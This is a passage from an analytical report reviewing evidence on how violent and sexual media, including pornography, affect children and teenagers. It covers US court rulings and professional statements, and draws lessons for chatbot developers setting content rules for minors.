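Parents' reports were less reassuring. An extra hour of play was associated with an increase of 15.6 percentage points in the share of boys who broke things on purpose. The increase was not statistically significant for the whole sample (p = 0.10), but it was for boys aged 12 and over. Parents see what happens at home, where boys usually play, and a game could make a boy break things there while keeping him away from fights outside.

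The diaries partly support this account. For each extra hour of predicted play, boys aged 12 to 18 spent about half an hour less away from home. In the full sample, however, an extra hour of play also went with 2.3 fewer hours of study, which is more time than the gaming alone could displace. Suziedelyte suggests that other activities increased along with gaming. The release dates may also partly reflect something else, such as school holidays.

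### How large an effect could these studies miss?

The film study makes a large immediate effect on serious violence very unlikely. Dahl and DellaVigna's figures imply about 20,000 assaults nationwide over the evenings and nights of a typical weekend. *Hannibal* drew 10.1 million viewers on its opening weekend. If the film had provoked one viewer in 1,000 into an assault that reached the police, it would have added about 10,000 assaults, a 50% rise. Dahl and DellaVigna instead estimated a fall of about 1,000. That estimate does not rule out one extra assault for every 10,000 viewers, because the time-use effect would outweigh it.

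Effects on teenagers are even easier to miss in the totals. Offenders aged 17 to 20 committed about 13 percent of the weekend assaults in the film study. If this group committed 5 percent more assaults, the total would rise by less than 1 percent, which is smaller than the ordinary variation from one weekend to the next.

These methods also can't detect harm that builds up slowly. Dahl and DellaVigna compared weekends within the same year, so their controls removed any effect that built up over several years, along with other gradual changes. The game-sales working paper could test only for effects over a few weeks. Ward used annual data and found that crime and death rates fell where the number of video game stores grew. But game stores may open in places where life is already improving, which would also explain the lower death rates.

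Much of what worries parents isn't a crime. A 9-year-old who can't sleep after a gory scene won't appear in police records, and neither will most 13-year-olds who shove a classmate.

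## The evidence on sexualized media and pornography

Chang and Bushman could let 10-year-olds play a version of *Minecraft* with guns, but no researcher can show them pornography, because that would be unethical and many countries forbid supplying it to minors. (In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages.) In Internet Solutions for Kids' *Violent Pornography Linked to Sexually Aggressive Behavior in Children and Adolescents* (2010), the survey researcher Michele Ybarra gave the "obvious ethical problems of purposefully exposing kids to pornography" as the reason so little was known about its effects. Nearly all the evidence on minors therefore comes from surveys and follow-up studies. These have the same problem as the surveys on violent games, because teenagers already interested in sex probably seek out sexual material.

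Researchers can run experiments with adults and milder material. *Sexual Media and Childhood Well-being and Health* (Collins, Strasburger and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which researchers randomly assigned college students to watch television episodes that did or did not show guilt or regret after sex. Students who saw the guilt or regret took a more negative view of premarital sex. But college students' answers on a questionnaire are weak evidence of what 14-year-olds would do over the following year.

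Sexual activity is also harder to judge as an outcome than aggression, because it may harm no one. Two 17-year-olds who have sex may both want it and use a condom. Researchers treat early intercourse, often defined as before 16, as a risk because unplanned pregnancies and infections are more common among those who start early. Sexual aggression, which ranges from harassment to rape, is easier to judge because it always has a victim.

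### Sex on television

In 2004 Rebecca Collins and colleagues at RAND published a survey of 1,792 adolescents aged 12 to 17. They estimated each adolescent's exposure to sexual content from viewing habits and an analysis of the programs, then interviewed them again a year later. Adolescents at the 90th percentile of exposure were about twice as likely to have started having intercourse during that year as those at the 10th percentile, after the researchers controlled for more than a dozen other factors. KFF Health News' *Teens With More Exposure to TV Sexual Content* quoted Collins as calling this "the strongest evidence yet" that such programs encourage adolescents to start having sex.

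Programs in which characters only talked about sex were linked to the same risk of teenagers starting to have sex as programs that showed it. If television influences teenagers by teaching them what is normal, talk might well be enough. But the result would be the same if teenagers who were about to start having sex preferred programs about it.

In a similar study published in 2006, Jane Brown and colleagues interviewed 1,017 middle-school students in North Carolina at ages 12 to 14 and again two years later, and scored the sexual content of the television, films, music and magazines each student used. According to the Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health, each 20 percent rise in the score was associated with a 50 percent higher risk of intercourse among white students when the analysis controlled only for demographics. Controlling also for factors such as parents' attitudes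 and friends' behavior cut that to 30 percent. Among Black students, the risk was 14 percent higher with only the demographic controls and not significantly higher with the full set. Since the estimates fell in both groups when the researchers added controls, they might have fallen further if the study had measured more of the students' circumstances.

### Matching similar teenagers

Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan reanalyzed Brown's data in 2011 by matching, which means comparing heavy and light users of sexual media who are alike in other ways. Here is an invented group of 200 teenagers, none of whom has had sex at the start:

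| Parents' supervision | Heavy viewers | Started having sex within a year | Light viewers | Started having sex within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Close | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 14 (14%) |

Overall, heavy viewers were nearly twice as likely to start having sex. Suppose we pair each loosely supervised light viewer with a loosely supervised heavy viewer, and each closely supervised heavy viewer with a closely supervised light viewer. This gives 20 loosely supervised pairs and 20 closely supervised pairs. Eight of the 40 heavy viewers in these pairs started having sex, as did 8 of the 40 light viewers. The original difference arose only because loosely supervised teenagers watched more sexual content and also started having sex earlier.

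Real teenagers differ in many more ways than this. Researchers therefore calculate a propensity score, the probability that a teenager with a given background is a heavy user, and match teenagers with similar scores. Steinberg matched them on relationships with parents, upbringing, school performance, religiousness and friends' sexual activity, according to WHYY's *New study disputed link between sex on TV and teens' sexual activity*. He told the interviewer that the effect of sexual media was "zero" after the link disappeared in the matched comparison.

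The original researchers replied in the same issue of the journal. Brown (2011), in *The Media Do Matter*, argued that the reanalysis fell short of the usual standards for propensity scores and so did not undermine the 2006 findings. Collins, Martino and Elliott (2011), in *Propensity Scoring and the Relationship Between Sexual Media and Adolescent Sexual Behavior*, objected that Steinberg and Monahan had not also adjusted the matched comparison for background factors (covariates). Matched teenagers are rarely identical, so this adjustment can remove differences that the matching missed.

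The RAND researchers also tried a propensity-score analysis on their own television data in *Relationships Between Adolescent Sexual Outcomes and Exposure to Sex in Media* (Collins, Martino and colleagues, 2011). Two of the three associations shrank modestly and the third did not shrink. The researchers concluded that an association exists but that the evidence "does not prove causality", which is more cautious than what Collins had told reporters in 2004.

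Matching balances only the traits that researchers measured, much as ordinary statistical controls do, so Steinberg and Monahan were wrong to argue that it deals better with unobserved confounders. Its advantage is that it avoids comparing teenagers who have no counterpart in the other group. But this shrinks the sample, and in the invented example matching discarded 120 of the 200 teenagers. A smaller sample makes a modest effect easier to miss, so Steinberg's "zero" was too strong.

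Matching on friends' sexual activity could also be overcontrol. Brown's students reported how many of their friends they believed had ever had sex. If sexual media make a 13-year-old think that everyone is having sex, matching on that belief removes part of the media's effect. If the belief is accurate and comes from the friends themselves, matching on it is right. The data can't distinguish between these cases. The television and North Carolina studies also used different samples and measures, so the exchange left the causal question open.

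### Pooled results on early sex

Ferguson and two colleagues later pooled 22 studies of sexual media other than pornography, covering about 22,000 young people. After controls, the correlation between exposure to these media and sexual behavior was 0.082, almost the same as the 0.08 that Prescott and colleagues found between violent games and aggression. The correlation for total media use was only 0.005, so sexual content mattered more than time spent on media, unlike in the games research. Ferguson and colleagues used the most conservative estimate when a paper offered several, so their average is probably too low, if anything.

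They also found a problem in a study of television and teenage pregnancy, which had put total viewing and viewing of sexual content into one statistical model although the two were closely related. The effects of closely related measures can be hard to separate, and a model may give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one. When the original researchers agreed to rerun the analysis with each measure separately, neither significantly predicted pregnancy. Collins, Strasburger and colleagues had cited a pregnancy result, apparently the same one, as a sign that television promotes riskier sex.

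A later meta-analysis, *Contributions of Mainstream Sexual Media Exposure to Sexual Attitudes, Perceived Peer Norms*, found stronger effects among adolescents than among young adults. Studies disagree on whether seeing sexual content in films is linked to adolescents having intercourse. *Greater Exposure to Sexual Content in Popular Movies Predicts Earlier Sexual Debut* followed American adolescents and found a link, but Parkes, Wight and colleagues (2013), in *Are sexual media exposure, parental restrictions on media use and co-viewing TV*, found none among 2,251 Scottish 14- and 15-year-olds.

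In the Scottish survey, intercourse was more common among teenagers who watched television and films in mixed-sex groups, and less common among those who watched with friends of their own sex. This pattern probably reflects who had a boyfriend or girlfriend more than what was on the screen.

The evidence linking pornography to early sex is no better. In *Exposure to Pornography and Adolescent Sexual Behavior*, Pathmendra, Raggatt and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 studies of people aged 10 to 19, seven of which did not define pornography. Eight studies looked at sex before 16, and five of those found a significant association. The two that followed adolescents over time conflicted. A Belgian study found that the odds of early sex were about five times as high for frequent users, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 18, while a Croatian study found no overall association. The reviewers concluded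 that these findings do not establish causation.

Results on risky sex conflict too. *Associations between adolescents' use of sexually explicit material and risky sexual behavior* found no significant link with unprotected sex or multiple partners in two Croatian panels. *Exposure to sexually explicit media in early adolescence* (Lin, Liu and Yi, 2020) found a link with risky sex in early adulthood among Taiwanese students followed since seventh grade. The study used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects exposure, as review scores did in the game-sales study. This method works only if the factor affects sexual behavior solely through exposure, and it is hard to be sure of that for anything in a 13-year-old's life.

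A 2026 Irish survey of teenagers, *Pornography use and its association with risk taking sexual behaviours*, found that those who had watched pornography in the past year reported very early first sex over twice as often as those who hadn't. The timing makes a causal reading difficult, because a 17-year-old's viewing in the past year can't have caused a first sexual experience several years earlier.

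### Pornography and sexual aggression

Ybarra and colleagues surveyed 1,588 Americans aged 10 to 15 in 2006, then twice more at intervals of about a year. They asked whether the children had looked at X-rated material on purpose, whether it was violent, and whether the children had been sexually aggressive. *X-rated material and perpetration of sexually aggressive behavior among children and adolescents* (2011) reports that an average of 23 percent had looked at such material on purpose and 5 percent had been sexually aggressive.

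After adjustment for other factors, seeing violent X-rated material was associated with 5.8 times the odds of sexual aggression, compared with seeing no X-rated material (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 10.5). For nonviolent material, the odds were 1.7 times as high, which was not statistically significant (0.94 to 2.9). Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 3 in 100 children who had seen no X-rated material were sexually aggressive, these figures would imply about 15 in 100 (9 to 25) among those who had seen violent material and about 5 in 100 (3 to 8) among those who had seen nonviolent material.

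The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between violent and nonviolent material is probably not due to chance. But nonviolent material could still be harmful, because its interval includes a near-tripling of the odds.

The study also provides weaker evidence of causation than its three-year length suggests. Its main analysis compared aggression with exposure over the same period, so it doesn't establish that the exposure came first. A boy who already wants to force someone may search for pornography that shows force. Children who admit to one forbidden thing on a questionnaire may also be more willing to admit to another.

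Reviewers have relied heavily on very few studies. *Pornography use and sexting amongst children and young people*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that three of them cited the same longitudinal study, so they don't independently confirm its result. That study linked pornography to sexual aggression only when the material was violent.

### Two meta-analyses, and a third

*A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) pooled 22 studies from seven countries. People who used more pornography committed more sexual aggression, among both males and females and in both one-time and longitudinal surveys. The link was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression. The average correlation was 0.28, much larger than any in the long-term research on violent games. If people were split at the median on both measures, about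 59 in every 100 heavier users would be in the more aggressive half, compared with 41 in every 100 lighter users.

Ferguson and Richard Hartley combined experiments, surveys and population studies in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020) and reached a very different conclusion. They found no evidence that nonviolent pornography was associated with sexual aggression, and the evidence from longitudinal studies was especially weak. Violent pornography was weakly correlated with sexual aggression, but they could not tell whether this was due to the pornography or the kind of person who chooses it. As in the games research, studies with better methods found smaller effects.

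They also found that sexual aggression tends to be lower where pornography is more available. This finding has the same weakness as the argument from falling crime rates, because many other things changed while the internet spread.

Bushman and Kepes, who had defended the research on violent games, again took the opposing side. *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes* (Burnay, Kepes and Bushman, 2021) pooled 166 studies with 124,236 participants. It found that aggression-related outcomes had a correlation of 0.25 with violent sexualized media and 0.15 with nonviolent sexualized media, with little sign that publication bias had distorted the results. For aggressive behavior alone, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.19.

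Those averages combine studies of "sexualized media" ranging from advertisements with scantily dressed women to hard-core pornography. More than half of the 321 effects were about attitudes, such as sexism or believing myths about rape. The aggressive behavior in the experiments was mostly acts such as harassing a supposed partner over a computer. Burnay and colleagues had predicted stronger effects on men because the material mostly presents women as objects for men. The effects were similar for both sexes, which their theory doesn't readily explain.

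All three meta-analyses find a stronger link when the material is violent. They differ on whether nonviolent pornography has any link, and none can show how much of the link is causal.

### Newer studies

*Prospective Associations Between Pornography Viewing and Sexual Aggression Among Adolescents* surveyed students five times over three years, starting at an average age of 13.7. Pornography use predicted later sexual harassment, and harassment predicted later pornography use. Both links were stronger among boys. If the influence runs in both directions, attributing the whole correlation in a one-time survey to pornography will exaggerate pornography's effect.

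Most of the newest work on violent pornography concerns adults. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men* (2025) found that sexual violence was related to how often men deliberately watched violent pornography, but not to how often they watched pornography in general. *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2025) found a link among men, which was stronger if they thought pornography was realistic and their friends believed myths about rape. Among women, it found a link only if their friends held such beliefs. *The Impact of Violent Pornography on Sexual Coercive Behaviors Among College Men* (2025) describes longitudinal research on this question as "largely absent".

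In *Violent pornography use and acceptance of sexual coercion in adolescents*, Schuster, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2025) found that adolescents who watched more violent pornography had lower sexual self-esteem and riskier ideas of how sex usually goes. Both were associated with greater acceptance of coercion on a questionnaire, which is different from coercing someone.

It also isn't clear what counts as violent. *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression* cites an analysis of more than 4,000 scenes from two mainstream websites, which found physical aggression in 35 to 45 percent of them, most often spanking, slapping, gagging and hair-pulling. By that definition, a teenager who visits such a site more than a few times will almost certainly see violent pornography. Far fewer teenagers will count as exposed if the survey question is about people being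 physically hurt. Neither definition depends on whether the characters consent, although a scene of rape and a scene of willing spanking could teach a 15-year-old very different things. The *Pornography Violence Exposure Scale*, published in 2026, grades exposure instead of dividing viewers into two groups, which should help distinguish between viewers when nearly all of them have seen some violence.

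Chatbot developers have better evidence for concern about violence in sexual material than about its explicitness. Such violence would include a mildly worded scene in which one character ignores another's refusal, which a filter for explicit words would let through.

### Sexualized images and body image

In 2007 an American Psychological Association task force reported on the sexualization of girls. The task force looked at ordinary media such as advertising, music videos and dolls, and linked sexualization to eating disorders, low self-esteem and depression. Much of its evidence came from young women in college rather than girls.

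The proposed mechanism is self-objectification, in which a girl who constantly sees women presented as bodies learns to watch her own body as an outsider would, becomes ashamed of how she looks, and is distracted from other things by monitoring herself. Researchers can test the first step in experiments because it is ethical to show a student a perfume advertisement.

Later work mostly supports that first step. Collins, Strasburger and colleagues cite a review by Monique Ward covering 1995 to 2015, in which more than 100 studies linked objectifying content to young people objectifying women or themselves. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Karsay, Knoll and Matthes found a correlation of about 0.19 between sexualizing media and self-objectification. But self-objectification is a way of thinking about one's body, and a parent can't infer from this correlation how many girls will develop an eating disorder.

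The evidence on games is more contested. Collins, Strasburger and colleagues describe research in which people who saw sexualized women in games were more tolerant of sexual harassment, and in which playing a sexualized female character seemed to lower players' confidence in their own abilities. But in 2022, Ferguson and colleagues pooled the studies of sexualized game characters and found no significant link with either sexism or players' well-being. These studies are few and mostly small, so the pooled result makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. It also averages over all players, so it could miss an effect on girls who already dislike their bodies, who may be the girls most at risk.

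### Sexual exploitation

All of these studies test whether seeing something changes the viewer, but some of the worst sexual harms to minors don't depend on such an effect. When someone makes a sexual image of a child, the child is the victim, and each person who passes the image on adds to the injury. An AI-generated sexual image of a real classmate humiliates that classmate even if it has no other effect on the people who see it. The case against such images would be just as strong if pornography had no effect on its viewers.

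The same applies to grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to get sexual images or contact, and to coercion, such as threatening to publish a picture unless the child sends more. The act itself harms an identifiable victim, so the case for forbidding it doesn't depend on research into its later effects. The review *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people* searched for studies published since 2010 on what happens to victims afterwards, which matters for deciding how to help them.

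Unwanted exposure is a milder case. Collins, Strasburger and colleagues report that 42 percent of Americans aged 10 to 17 had seen pornography online, but only 27 percent said they had viewed it intentionally. A 12-year-old who asks for a bedtime story and gets a sex scene has reason to object, even if the distress passes within an hour. A developer can avoid this without restricting any legitimate request by never introducing sexual content that a young user didn't ask for.

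Firm rules therefore make sense here, although they don't for a fictional knife fight. The harm is severe and certain, and people lose almost nothing of value when a system refuses to sexualize a child or to write a message pressuring one for pictures, so the decision doesn't depend on whether a correlation is 0.08 or 0.28.

Researchers sometimes blur this distinction. *Is exposure to online misogyny associated with mental health outcomes* (2026) found only six longitudinal studies on girls' and young women's later mental health, and it grouped exposure to pornography with online sexual harassment. Watching a pornographic video is very different from receiving threats from classmates, so an average across the two would not describe either well.

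Sexual roleplay between a chatbot and a 13-year-old is harder to classify. There may be no adult behind the character, but the child does more than watch. A character that flatters the child, asks for secrecy and keeps pressing after a refusal behaves as a groomer does, and might make that behavior seem normal when it comes from a real adult. Research on pornography offers almost no guidance. Pathmendra and colleagues even left app names out of their literature search, because people also use apps for interactive sexual experiences, which their definition of pornography did not cover.

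### Sexual health information

A strict rule about sexual content can also block questions about condoms, and filters have often blocked this kind of information. In a 2015 survey that Collins, Strasburger and colleagues cite, 18 percent of American teenagers had researched sexually transmitted diseases online, and 23 percent got at least some of their health information from social media. Some of these teenagers would be too embarrassed to ask a parent or doctor.

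The media-effects research is itself a reason to answer teenagers' questions about sex. Teenagers who saw a television episode about how well condoms work changed their beliefs about whether condoms usually prevent pregnancy. In the 2004 television survey, Black adolescents who saw more portrayals of sexual risks or safety were less likely to start having sex in the following year. Anyone who believes that television can teach teenagers to have sex earlier should also believe that it can teach them to be careful, though this evidence has the usual weaknesses of surveys.

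Victims of abuse have the most to lose from filters that react only to certain words. Collins, Strasburger and colleagues report that between 5 and 7 percent of American minors in national surveys had sent a sexual image of themselves, sometimes under pressure. Recipients sometimes pass these images on for revenge, and prosecutors have charged some of the young senders under child pornography laws. A 14-year-old in that position who asks a chatbot what to do will have to mention nudity, a minor and perhaps a threat, so such a filter will turn away the person the rule is meant to protect.

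Refusing to answer a minor's question about sex doesn't remove the curiosity either. In a Swedish study of young men that Pathmendra and colleagues reviewed, 38 percent of frequent pornography users thought pornography was one of the best ways to learn about sex, compared with 18 percent of the others.

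## How courts and professional bodies judged the evidence

Judges and professional associations have had to take positions on this evidence while researchers still disagreed about it. US courts have let states keep sexual material from minors, but not violent games, although the evidence of harm is uncertain for both. The rulings differ mainly because the judges required different degrees of proof.

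The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), a briefing for Congress, explains the three tests that courts apply to such restrictions. Under rational-basis review, the easiest to pass, a law only has to be reasonably related to a legitimate government interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest must be important and the law can't be much broader than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the government must prove that its interest is compelling and that no less restrictive law would serve it.

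### Magazines in 1968

The defendant in *Ginsberg v. New York*, a 1968 Supreme Court case, ran a stationery store and luncheonette on Long Island and had sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. Adults could legally buy the magazines, but New York made it a crime to sell anyone under 17 pictures of nudity that were "harmful to minors". Pictures met that definition if they appealed mainly to a prurient interest, offended adult standards of what is suitable for minors, and had no redeeming social importance for minors.

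Obscenity is one of the few kinds of speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that a state could define it more broadly for minors than for adults. New York therefore had to show only that its legislators were "not irrational" to think the material harmful. The legislators had gone further and called it a "basic factor" in impairing young people's moral development. Brennan thought it "very doubtful" that this was an accepted scientific fact, and he noted a growing consensus that a causal link had been neither demonstrated nor disproved, but he upheld the conviction.

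Brennan also pointed out that parents could still buy the magazines for their children. In that respect the law resembled a locked default that a parent can change.

In a footnote, Brennan quoted Dr. Gaylin of Columbia University, who reported that some psychiatrists worried less about children reading pornography than about adults permitting it. On this view, a child who reads a forbidden magazine knows that adults disapprove, while open permission suggests that they approve. This was clinical opinion, not data, but if it is right, a chatbot that readily writes sexual scenes for a 14-year-old might do more harm than a website the child visits in secret.

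Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Black. He conceded that a legislature could rationally believe in the harm, but he objected to using so weak a test for speech. The test demanded so little evidence that Douglas could support the belief by citing, among others, Anthony Comstock, a 19th-century campaigner who thought such books were traps set by Satan.

### Violent games in 2011

California passed a law in 2005 banning the sale or rental of certain violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. It covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, and it borrowed much of its wording from obscenity law. The games industry sued before the state could enforce it.

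In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), Justice Scalia wrote for five Supreme Court justices that violence is not obscenity, however shocking. He added that the country had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, and gave the example of Hansel and Gretel, who bake their captor in an oven. California's law therefore faced strict scrutiny. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, and asked the justices to accept its legislators' prediction instead. Scalia refused, writing that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and so "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

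California relied mainly on research by Craig Anderson and a few other psychologists. Scalia repeated a lower court's complaint that nearly all of it was based on correlation, and added that it showed at best tiny effects, such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after a violent game. He saw no compelling state interest in preventing the effect found in one study, where children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore".

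The complaint about correlation was the weakest part of Scalia's argument, because his own example of louder noises matches the noise-blast experiments, which were randomized. His point about the small size of the effects was stronger, and later corrections for publication bias have reduced the estimates further.

Scalia also used Anderson's testimony against the state. Anderson had said in a similar lawsuit that violent television had about the same effect as violent games, and that researchers had found the same effects with Bugs Bunny cartoons, the all-ages game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and even a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, and it let a child have any game that a parent, aunt or uncle approved. Scalia concluded that this was no way to deal with a serious danger, and he suspected that the legislators simply disliked violent games.

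Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because its wording was too vague. He warned the majority not to assume that a new technology is the same as an older one. Scalia had answered California's point about interactivity by citing choose-your-own-adventure books, which have let children decide the plot since at least 1969. Alito's caution seems to fit chatbots better, because those books offered only a few fixed endings.

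Justices Breyer and Thomas dissented separately. Thomas argued that minors have no right to be spoken to without their parents' consent. Breyer, like the majority, applied strict scrutiny, but he gave weight to how little the law restricted, since adults could buy any game and so could a child with a parent's help. He listed studies on both sides in two appendixes and wrote that he lacked the expertise "to say definitively who is right." He therefore deferred to the medical and psychological associations that had reviewed the research, and to the legislature.

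Breyer overstated some of the studies when he wrote that longitudinal research had found that violent games cause aggression. Such research can't establish causation by itself. Scalia objected that if Breyer couldn't say whether the studies on his side were right, he couldn't say that California had met its burden of proof.

Breyer argued that the ruling made the law inconsistent, because a state could stop a shop from selling a 13-year-old boy a picture of a naked woman but not a game in which he ties up, tortures and kills a woman.

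### Age checks in 2025

A 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to check that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites must use government identification or transaction records, and those that don't comply risk penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The law's sponsors said that online pornography is addictive, harms the developing brain and leads to risky sexual behavior, but the research on at least the last of these claims is much less clear.

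Three courts heard *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, and each applied a different test. The district court used strict scrutiny and blocked the state's age checks, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court used rational-basis review and allowed the checks. In 2025, six Supreme Court justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld them.

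Justice Thomas reasoned for the majority that the 1968 ruling lets states keep this material from minors, and that checking ages is an ordinary way of doing so. He considered the burden on adults incidental because their right to see the material doesn't include a right to avoid proving their age. Filtering software might work as well or better, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a state to choose the least restrictive method.

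Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, argued in dissent that the law burdens adults' access to protected speech because of its content, which ordinarily triggers strict scrutiny (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). Adults might avoid a site that asks for their identity, since someone could hack or subpoena its records. But she thought the law might well pass strict scrutiny. Her main disagreement with Thomas was about how carefully to protect adults, so the case did little to test the claims about teenagers.

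Texas had also required the websites to post a warning repeating its sponsors' claims that pornography is addictive and weakens brain function. The Texas Tribune reported that the appeals court struck down this requirement. Texas could still restrict minors' access without proving those claims.

### What the rulings mean for a company

| Ruling | Restriction | Test | What the state had to show | Who won |
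|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Sale of magazines with nudity to under-17s | Rational basis | A belief in harm that was not irrational | New York |
| 2011 | Sale of violent games to minors | Strict scrutiny | A compelling need, with proof of causation | The games industry |
| 2025 | Age checks on pornographic websites | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest, without much unnecessary burden on speech | Texas |

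The strength of the evidence doesn't explain these results. California could cite experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies in 2011, while the Supreme Court itself said that nobody had answered the question in New York's case either way. New York would almost certainly have lost under the test that California faced.

All three rulings limit governments, so they don't bind a company that chooses its own defaults. A developer can decide without proof of harm that its chatbot won't role-play a knife fight with a 14-year-old user. But if a law required developers to make that choice, a court would have to decide which legal test applied.

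In the 2011 ruling, Scalia held only that California had not justified a legal ban, so a developer also cannot cite the ruling as a finding that violent games are safe. Scalia acknowledged that the games might be a problem and that "perhaps none of us would allow our own children to play them."

Scalia's point about cartoons is still useful to AI developers. If a chatbot refuses to roleplay a sword fight but writes the same fight as a short story, its developer should be able to explain why roleplay is worse. If the developer can't, the rule probably reflects discomfort with the format more than a judgment about harm.

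### The American Psychological Association changes its wording

Breyer deferred to professional bodies, so the soundness of his conclusion depended on the soundness of their statements. In 2000 the American Psychological Association and five medical associations said that more than 1,000 studies "point overwhelmingly to a causal connection" between media violence and aggressive behavior in some children. In a 2005 resolution on games, the psychological association said that exposure to violent games increases aggressive behavior, aggressive thoughts and angry feelings, and makes players less helpful. It added that practicing violence and being rewarded for it might have more effect than watching it on television.

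The passages Breyer quoted from these statements give no effect sizes. A judge who read them would not have learned that "aggressive behavior" could mean delivering a noise blast, or that critics thought the effects too small to matter.

The Association later appointed a task force to review the research again. In 2013 about 230 scholars sent the task force an open letter urging the Association to retire its earlier statements, arguing that the evidence was too weak and inconsistent to support them. The letter showed that many qualified people rejected what the Association had presented as settled. But neither the number of signatures nor the number of associations behind the 2000 statement shows who was right.

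The task force reported in 2015 that it had found 170 articles published between 2009 and 2013, of which 31 passed its strictest screening. It concluded that violent games are linked to aggression, but that there was too little research to say whether they contribute to criminal violence. The Association adopted a similar new resolution, which improved on the 2005 wording by separating aggression from violence.

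Ferguson and two colleagues then tried to repeat the task force's calculations in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force* (2020). They had difficulty, because some of the included studies seemed to contain no relevant data and the task force had left out many others that were available. Their own analysis found these relationships with violent games:

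| Outcome | Relationship |
|---|---|
| Aggressive behavior | Negligible |
| Helpful behavior | Negligible |
| Aggressive feelings and thoughts | Small |
| Desensitization | Stronger |

They thought that weak methods and researchers' expectations had inflated even these results, especially in experiments. Ferguson's choices are likely to lean toward small effects, just as Anderson's might lean the other way. The desensitization result is more persuasive because it goes against Ferguson's usual position. It also suggests that the Association had emphasized the wrong outcome, since the public argument centered on behavior, which had the weakest support.

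In March 2020 the Association revised its resolution. It kept its claim, which Ferguson disputes, that there is a small, reliable link between violent games and aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing. But it now warned that attributing violence to video games, as politicians had often done after mass shootings, is not scientifically sound and draws attention away from other causes. The revision mainly made it more explicit that the claim about aggression doesn't cover violence.

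### Two surveys of experts

A judge or developer who can't assess the studies might ask what most experts think. Two surveys published in 2015 gave very different impressions of expert opinion.

For their paper *There Is Broad Consensus*, Bushman, Gollwitzer and Cruz asked media researchers, pediatricians and parents whether violent games can increase aggressive behavior in children. About 66 percent of the researchers agreed, as did 67 percent of the parents and 90 percent of the pediatricians. About 17 percent of the researchers disagreed, and the rest were undecided. Excluding the undecided raises agreement among researchers to roughly 80 percent. Both figures are clear majorities, but "consensus" is a strong word when a third of the researchers did not agree.

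Quandt and colleagues surveyed more than 500 people who study digital games, and only a small minority saw violent games as a serious problem for society.

The surveys' wording can account for much of the difference. A researcher who believes that violent games make a small number of teenagers more aggressive should agree that violent games *can* increase aggression, since even a tiny effect on a few children would make the statement true. The same researcher could reasonably deny that games are a serious social problem compared with poverty or family violence, and so could answer both surveys honestly but appear to be on opposite sides.

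The results also depend on who was surveyed. Games scholars include people who study design, culture and players, and many probably chose the field because they enjoy games. Media psychologists are more likely to have trained in a tradition that looks for harmful effects. Few pediatricians do this research. Their own academy had announced in 2009 that violent games increase aggression, so their 90 percent probably reflects how widely that announcement had spread more than the evidence for it.

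A better survey would ask experts how large they think the effect is, on which outcome and for which children. Many of the people who disagreed about a "serious problem" might give similar estimates.

### Speaking before the evidence is in

When a professional body overstates a finding, people who can't check it repeat the error. Justice Breyer quoted the American Psychological Association's 2005 resolution in a Supreme Court opinion, and the Association replaced the resolution four years after that opinion. Overstatement also makes people trust the Association less, including on questions where its evidence is better.

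Defenders of early statements reasonably reply that research on children takes decades, so if violent games do make some children more aggressive, a body that waits for certainty leaves parents without advice while a generation grows up. Breyer added that a mistaken restriction would have done little harm, because any parent could override it. The case for acting on weak evidence is much stronger when the restriction is mild and easy to reverse.

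That reply justifies acting early, but not describing weak evidence as strong. In 1968 Brennan upheld New York's law in an opinion that called its claim about harm very doubtful as science. The American Psychological Association could have been equally frank in 2005 and still advised parents to be careful. A company that restricts violent roleplay for teenagers can call the rule a precaution without telling parents that research has shown such scenes to be dangerous.

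## Do ratings, filters and age checks work?

Justice Breyer's case for a mild restriction assumed that it would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. But a restriction may do more harm than expected, and it may not work. A filter may block a page about contraception, and a 15-year-old may get around the same filter in a minute. Even someone who is sure that violent or sexual material harms children needs to know what each kind of restriction does in practice.

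### Ratings and the shops that enforce them

Ratings depend on someone judging a finished work before its release. For boxed games in the United States, trained raters at the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), an industry body, review the publisher's written answers and a video of the game's most extreme scenes. PEGI, the European system, also starts with a questionnaire, which independent administrators check. For most downloaded games, the publisher's answers to an online form generate the rating automatically. Examiners at the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) watch each film and apply published guidelines.

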